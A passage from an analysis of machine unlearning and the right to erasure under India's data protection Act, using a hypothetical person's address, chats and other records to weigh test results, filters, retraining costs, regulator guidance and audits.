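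Other studies disagree about how much the effects of unlearning carry over between languages. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) found that they mostly stayed in the language of deletion, with partial transfer between similar languages such as English and French. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that transfer depended on shared script, language family and how much of each language the model had seen in pretraining. On that basis, a deletion in English should carry over less well to Tamil, which shares neither script nor family with English. Lizzo and Heck did not test Tamil, and the averages from Skow and colleagues do not show how much carries over to any single language.

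Skow and colleagues found that deleting the fact in every language did more damage to the facts the model should keep and to its writing in other languages. They developed a way to choose a few languages so that deleting the fact in those should cover the rest. On invented facts, this method reduced the access that remained in the other languages by 7.8% to 27.3% compared with the average choice. On 100 real news documents with human translations into languages including Hindi and Bengali, the reduction was at most 6.1% for one family of models and 2.6% for another.

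### What a pass proves about one person

Suppose Meera were one of the 20 people in TOFU's largest deletion, with 20 of the 400 questions about her. If unlearning worked perfectly for the other 19 people and not at all for her, the gap D between the unlearned and retrained models could be at most 0.05, because her questions make up 5% of the total. With 400 questions, the p-value falls below 0.1 only when D exceeds about 0.086. The model would pass with a forget quality of about 0.7 or higher, well above 0.315, the best English result in Lizzo and Heck's comparison of methods.

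A pass therefore means that, for the questions and language tested and at the time of the test, the model's answers about the deleted people as a group were hard to distinguish from those of a model not trained on their data. That is good news for most of the group, but it doesn't assure any individual member.

Testing Meera's facts separately would avoid the averaging, but it would still only weakly predict which ones would return after further training. When Song and colleagues tried to forecast this for individual facts, their audit did barely better than chance. The best of the other signals they tried, the probability the model gave to the right answer beforehand, scored only 0.582, where 0.5 is chance. A developer could truthfully report that its model no longer gave Meera's address and still be unable to rule out that a later update would bring it back.

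A failed test is much stronger evidence than a passed one. If the edited model gives Meera's full address in answer to a question that does not contain it, and gives no such answer for people it never encountered, the address is still in the weights, whatever the model's average score. She or the Board would need only one such result to show that the unlearning had failed, provided the answer did not come from a web search or a stored chat.

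## Which erasure duties a developer could meet

Testing cannot assure Meera that an edited model has permanently lost her address, so it matters what the Act means by requiring a developer to "erase" her data. Neither the Act nor the Rules define the word. The Act's definition of processing lists "erasure or destruction", which suggests that a developer can erase data without destroying whatever held it. In its ordinary sense, "erase" probably means that neither the developer nor anyone working for it can get the data back.

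### Erasing data in four places

The developer has to delete the record from the training corpus and from every working copy, including tokenised files and backups. Finding the record is harder than deleting it, because web text has no field identifying the people it mentions. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026), guidance from France's data protection authority, suggests that a developer ask the person for the URLs of the web pages concerned and index its corpus by URL. That would work for the forum post if Meera knows its URL.

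Erasure duties are easiest to meet for chat logs, because the developer can find a user's chats by account number and delete them once the mandatory one-year retention period has passed. Other users' chats that mention that user are as hard to find as web text that does.

An assistant's retrieval stores, such as its search index, cache and memory feature, may keep versions of a record after the developer deletes the original, so the developer must delete those versions too. Xu and colleagues treat deleting a record, clearing a memory and suppressing an answer as separate outcomes, each needing its own evidence. When a bank connects its own documents to a developer's model, CNIL would direct requests about those documents to the bank. The Act leads to the same result because the bank decides why to process the documents.

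The weights have no entry to delete, and there are two competing views of what the developer must do about them.

### The argument that deletion and a filter are enough

1. The duty to erase applies to personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person.
2. Once the developer has deleted Meera's records from the corpus, logs and retrieval stores, people can reach information about her only through the model's answers.
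3. An output filter blocks those answers.
4. Information that nobody can obtain is no longer personal data in any practical sense.
5. The developer has therefore erased it.

European law offers some support for filtering. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) compares it to the remedy in a 2019 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. Google had to hide certain results from people searching for someone's name, but not necessarily delete the information from its underlying storage.

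The comparison is limited because the ruling concerned links to pages that other people had published, whereas the developer's own model holds Meera's address. The third and fourth steps are the weakest. Filters miss some wordings, and the developer's engineers can run the model without them. If restricting access counted as erasure, a company could meet its duty to erase a customer's file by locking it in a cabinet.

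### The argument that only a change to the weights is enough

1. If a user can extract Meera's address from the weights, they contain personal data about her.
2. Storage is processing, so the developer needs a legal ground for as long as it keeps those weights.
3. Section 8(7) excuses a developer from erasing data only when a law requires it to keep the data, not when erasure is difficult or expensive.
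4. A filter leaves the weights unchanged.
5. The developer must therefore change the weights or stop keeping the model.

The argument is sound for data that someone can extract, but the model will not have memorised most records. *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights* (Shrishak, 2025), an expert report for the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), takes the wider view that erasure means deleting both the training data and its influence on the model. That would cover every record, whether or not the model memorised it. The Indian Act's wording does not go that far. It protects personal data, and a tiny change across billions of model parameters reveals nothing about Meera if nobody can recover anything from it.

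Changing the weights may not be enough either. Bogen and colleagues note that a model retrained without a phone number could still generate that number from the patterns of other numbers. It could also infer a person's health from what a user types about her and what it learned from data about similar people. In their copyright example, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures could still draw something close to Mickey Mouse, because the pictures included people's photographs from places such as Disney World. A developer might therefore have to filter the model's answers as well as retrain it.

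### Which argument fits the Act

Bogen and colleagues argue that removing data from a model and suppressing it in the outputs are different goals, and that neither can replace the other. They add that suppressing outputs may not be a relevant remedy when the complaint is that a company used data without consent. This matters in India because the Act relies heavily on consent. When Meera withdraws consent to training on her chats, she objects to their use, whether or not the model ever repeats them.

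They also expect judges and regulators to ask whether a developer took reasonable steps, not whether it achieved perfect results. Section 8(7) contains no such standard. Reasonable steps would matter more when the Data Protection Board sets a penalty, since section 33 requires the Board to consider what the developer did to mitigate the breach.

Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for matching a retrained model. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, instead use "untraining" for removing the influence of particular examples and "unlearning" for also removing the wider pattern those examples came from. Erasing Meera's chats is untraining. Erasing her address falls between the two, because the Act protects the information wherever the model learned it, not just in one document.

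Removing one person's data can also harm others. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, show that for some tasks, an attacker who controls a few records can reconstruct almost the whole dataset by requesting deletions, even if the system retrains perfectly each time. For example, if a company publishes the total salary of ten people, and then the total without one of them, anyone can subtract to find that person's salary. The result concerns particular computations and does not show that the attack would work on a language model, but it is a reason not to release a new model after every request.

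The better reading of the Act is that deleting the stored copies is enough if nobody can realistically recover a record from the weights. Otherwise, the developer has to remove the information from the weights, and a filter only limits the harm until it does.

### What CNIL and the EDPB's expert recommend

CNIL applies the GDPR's rights to training data and to any model that is not anonymous. It considers retraining the most effective response and lets developers do it periodically, so that one run covers many requests. The GDPR gives a company one month to respond to a request, or up to three for complex or numerous ones. If the next run falls after the deadline, the developer can use filters in the meantime.

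If retraining would be disproportionate, CNIL accepts filters alone, provided the developer shows that people cannot get around them. It weighs the sensitivity of the data and the risk to the person against the cost to the company. For example, a developer may in principle refuse to erase a public figure's data from a language model that correctly describes public officials, but a company whose insurance model reveals the settlement of someone's claim must offer a solution.

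For filtering a model's answers, CNIL prefers a general rule that detects and masks personal data over a list of people who have objected. Such a list is itself sensitive, and a filter built on it can change the model's answers enough to reveal who is on it.

CNIL's current guidance is more lenient than its *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2024), which offered retraining but not output filters as a response to requests about a model. In 2024, CNIL also expected developers that scrape the web to keep the address of each page, which the current guidance treats as one option. CNIL may change its position again, since Digital Watch's *French data protection authority sets out 2026 GDPR and AI guidance agenda* lists more work on models that are not anonymous.

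Shrishak is stricter, arguing that retraining without the data implements the right to erasure effectively but that approximate methods lack strong guarantees. He also criticises a common check, which tests whether an attacker can tell that a record was in the training data. A well-built model may resist that attack before any unlearning, so passing the check is weak evidence that the record was erased. The EDPB published Shrishak's report but has not adopted its views as an official position.

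Instead of retraining for each request, Shrishak suggests training with differential privacy and retiring the model once enough people have asked for deletion. The developer would still delete each person's stored data when she asked.

An Indian developer could not rely on CNIL's balancing test with much confidence. CNIL links it to the GDPR's right to object, which involves weighing both sides' interests, while section 8(7) has no such test. The Board could still accept periodic retraining, because section 6(6) allows a reasonable time to stop processing after someone withdraws consent.

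### What OpenAI offers people who ask

According to OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, anyone, with or without an account, can ask the company to stop information about them from appearing in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI cites privacy laws such as the GDPR in offering this. Requesters must specify the information, link to chats in which it appeared, explain why it is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or out of date, and prove their identity.

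OpenAI then weighs her privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest. Meera would have a good chance of getting her address removed, because she is a private individual and its appearance could affect her safety. She would have less chance with her entry as a company director, because OpenAI considers whether information comes from an official register and relates to a professional role.

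OpenAI promises only to change the answers and does not mention deleting anything from the corpus or weights. This is suppression, in Bogen and colleagues' terms. Meera can still use it for data she never consented to share, an option the Act does not give her. But she must first get ChatGPT to reveal her address and then send OpenAI an identity document, which Rule 8(3) would probably require the company to keep for at least a year.

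### Options before and after training

Personal data is easiest to remove before training. Developers can leave out sources that mostly contain private details, mask contact information and honour objections they have already received. CNIL's 2024 text also recommended waiting between assembling the data and training on it, so that people could object in time. But filtering out every name would stop the model from learning about prime ministers and novelists.

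If a model has already been trained on the data, the developer can leave that data out of the next model. This works only if it trains the new model from scratch or from a checkpoint saved before training on the data. A new release built on the old weights will inherit what they memorised. As with a filter, the developer also needs some record of Meera's details to recognise them if its crawler finds them again.

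A developer that has erased its entire corpus cannot retrain the model to exclude a particular record, as Shrishak notes. CNIL does not require companies to keep training data just to answer requests. Deleting the corpus meets one duty but makes exact removal from the weights impractical.

An output filter takes effect almost at once, so it is the best first response to a dangerous disclosure such as a home address. In India, it would have to recognise the address in several scripts and spellings.

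Approximate unlearning is less reliable because deleted facts can return after further training or in another language, and CNIL does not list it among its two main techniques. It could still reduce the risk until the next retraining if the developer tested the result. Rule 8(3) helps by requiring the developer to keep a copy of the unwanted text for a year. Using that copy to remove the data from the weights seems a legitimate part of erasure, though the Rules do not mention it.

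### The cost of retraining

At an assumed price of $2 per hour, the 1.7 million processor-hours that Lizzo and Heck give for training Llama 2 70B would cost $3.4 million. The yearly cost of retraining per request is

$$\text{cost per request} = \frac{C \times r}{N}$$

where C is the cost of one run, r is the number of runs a year and N is the number of requests a year. The table assumes 10,000 requests. The middle two schedules meet CNIL's three-month limit, taken as 13 weeks, without relying on filters. With 1,000 processors a run takes ten weeks, which leaves three weeks to collect requests. With 10,000 processors it takes one week, which leaves twelve.

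| Schedule | Runs a year | Yearly cost | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate run for each request | 10,000 | $34 billion | $3.4 million |
| Every three weeks, 1,000 processors per run | 17.3 | $59 million | $5,900 |
| Every twelve weeks, 10,000 processors per run | 4.3 | $15 million | $1,500 |
| Once a year, with filters in the meantime | 1 | $3.4 million | $340 |

These figures leave out staff, failed runs, fine-tuning and testing, and hold only if ten times as many processors work ten times as fast. A leading model in 2026 needs far more computation. If it needed 100 times as much, a yearly run would cost $340 million, or $34,000 per request.

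Retraining separately for each request is unrealistic, but the yearly figure may overstate the burden. If a developer is already planning to train a new model from scratch, the only added cost is finding and removing the records. Batching does little to reduce the cost per request of identifying the person and searching the corpus, so for a popular service that cost could exceed each request's share of the computing cost.

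Erasing chats should be much cheaper, because the developer can keep its pretrained model and repeat only the fine-tuning. If fine-tuning took 1% of the computation, each run would cost $34,000, and monthly runs would cost about $41 per request at the same volume. The Act's clearest erasure duty is therefore also the cheapest to meet exactly, provided the developer keeps a copy of the model saved before any training on chats.

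Retraining a model the size of Llama 2 70B would cost about ₹31 crore, assuming 90 rupees to the dollar. The maximum fine of ₹50 crore could therefore be a reason to retrain a model of that size, but not a leading model.

### Weights that other people have downloaded

A developer that publishes its weights cannot recall the copies or impose a filter on them. If the weights contain Meera's address, each company in India that keeps a copy is probably a separate data fiduciary, so section 8(7) does not make the original developer erase those copies. She would have to complain about each company separately, and the Act would not cover people who run the model for purely personal purposes.

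CNIL asks developers to supply updated models, to encourage users to delete or replace earlier ones and, if necessary, to require them by contract to use a recent version. A licence term like this could influence a bank or hospital, but not an anonymous user. Releasing a corrected model beside the old one also creates a risk. Shrishak warns that someone who can query a model before and after unlearning may be able to work out what the developer removed.

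In August 2026 CNIL updated Genmod, a tool that uses public data from the model-sharing site Hugging Face to trace which published models descend from which. If a model has memorised personal data, the tool can list later models that may have inherited that data. It cannot find private copies, and it does not test whether those models still hold the data.

Developers that publish weights therefore need to filter personal data and test for extraction before release. They have a strong reason not to fine-tune a published model on users' chats, since they could not fully honour a later withdrawal of consent. Warning users of this in the notice would not solve the problem, because section 6(2) invalidates any part of a consent that infringes the Act.

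### Proving compliance

Rule 13 of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's Rules requires a significant data fiduciary, a company the government has designated for extra duties, to carry out a data protection impact assessment and an audit every twelve months. Whoever conducts them must report the significant observations to the Board.

Rule 13(3) also requires the company to check that its technical measures, "including algorithmic software", are not likely to put people's rights at risk. The rule covers software for storing, displaying, publishing and sharing personal data, among other operations, but does not mention training. An assistant that gives someone's address in an answer is displaying personal data, so the company would have to check the assistant and its filters. Whether the duty extends to stored weights depends again on whether they contain personal data.

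Because the weights alone cannot prove that a record is gone, an auditor would need evidence of the procedure, such as the replay records that Abdullah X describes. Few developers are likely to have kept such records for existing models, but an auditor could still:

- follow a sample of erasure requests through the corpus, logs, backups and retrieval stores;
- check that the data for the next training run left out the deleted records;
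- try to extract the deleted information from the weights without the filter, in several languages;
- repeat the extraction tests after each update to the model.

Xu and colleagues propose a useful rule for such audits, that a claim of removal is unsupported if a test is missing. A developer that tested only its filtered assistant could then claim that its filter worked, but not that it had erased the data from the model.

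If a company mishandles an erasure request just after its yearly audit, the mistake could go unnoticed until the next one. The audit report goes to the Board, not to the person who made the request, and the company chooses and pays its auditor. Companies that the government has not designated need no audit under Rule 13, so their own records would be the main evidence. Shrishak recommends logging every change to a model, and CNIL recommends telling the person whether the company applied her request to the training data, the model or both.

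Rule 13(4) could make retraining harder for foreign developers. It lets the government require significant data fiduciaries to keep specified kinds of personal data in India. If those kinds included chats, a developer would have to fine-tune on them in India, and perhaps keep the resulting weights there too.

### The five records together

The table assumes that no research exemption or government notification applies, and that the developer still holds the records when the main duties begin in May 2027.

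| Record | Scope of the Act | Ground for training | Erasure right | Feasible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her blog post | Outside, except for passages about other people | None needed | None | Developer may choose to leave it out of the next model |
| The newspaper article | Inside, except for what she gave the reporter to publish | None | No right to request erasure, but she can complain | Delete it from the corpus and leave it out of the next model, with a filter for private details until then |
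| Her entry as a company director | Outside, if company law requires publication | None needed | None | None required |
| Her home address | Inside, unless she published it herself | None | No right to request erasure, but she can complain | Filter it at once, delete it from the corpus and test the weights, then retrain or withdraw the model if anyone can extract it |
| Her chats with the assistant | Inside | Consent | She can withdraw consent and request erasure | Stop training on them, clear the assistant's memory, repeat the fine-tuning without them and delete the last copy after the compulsory year |
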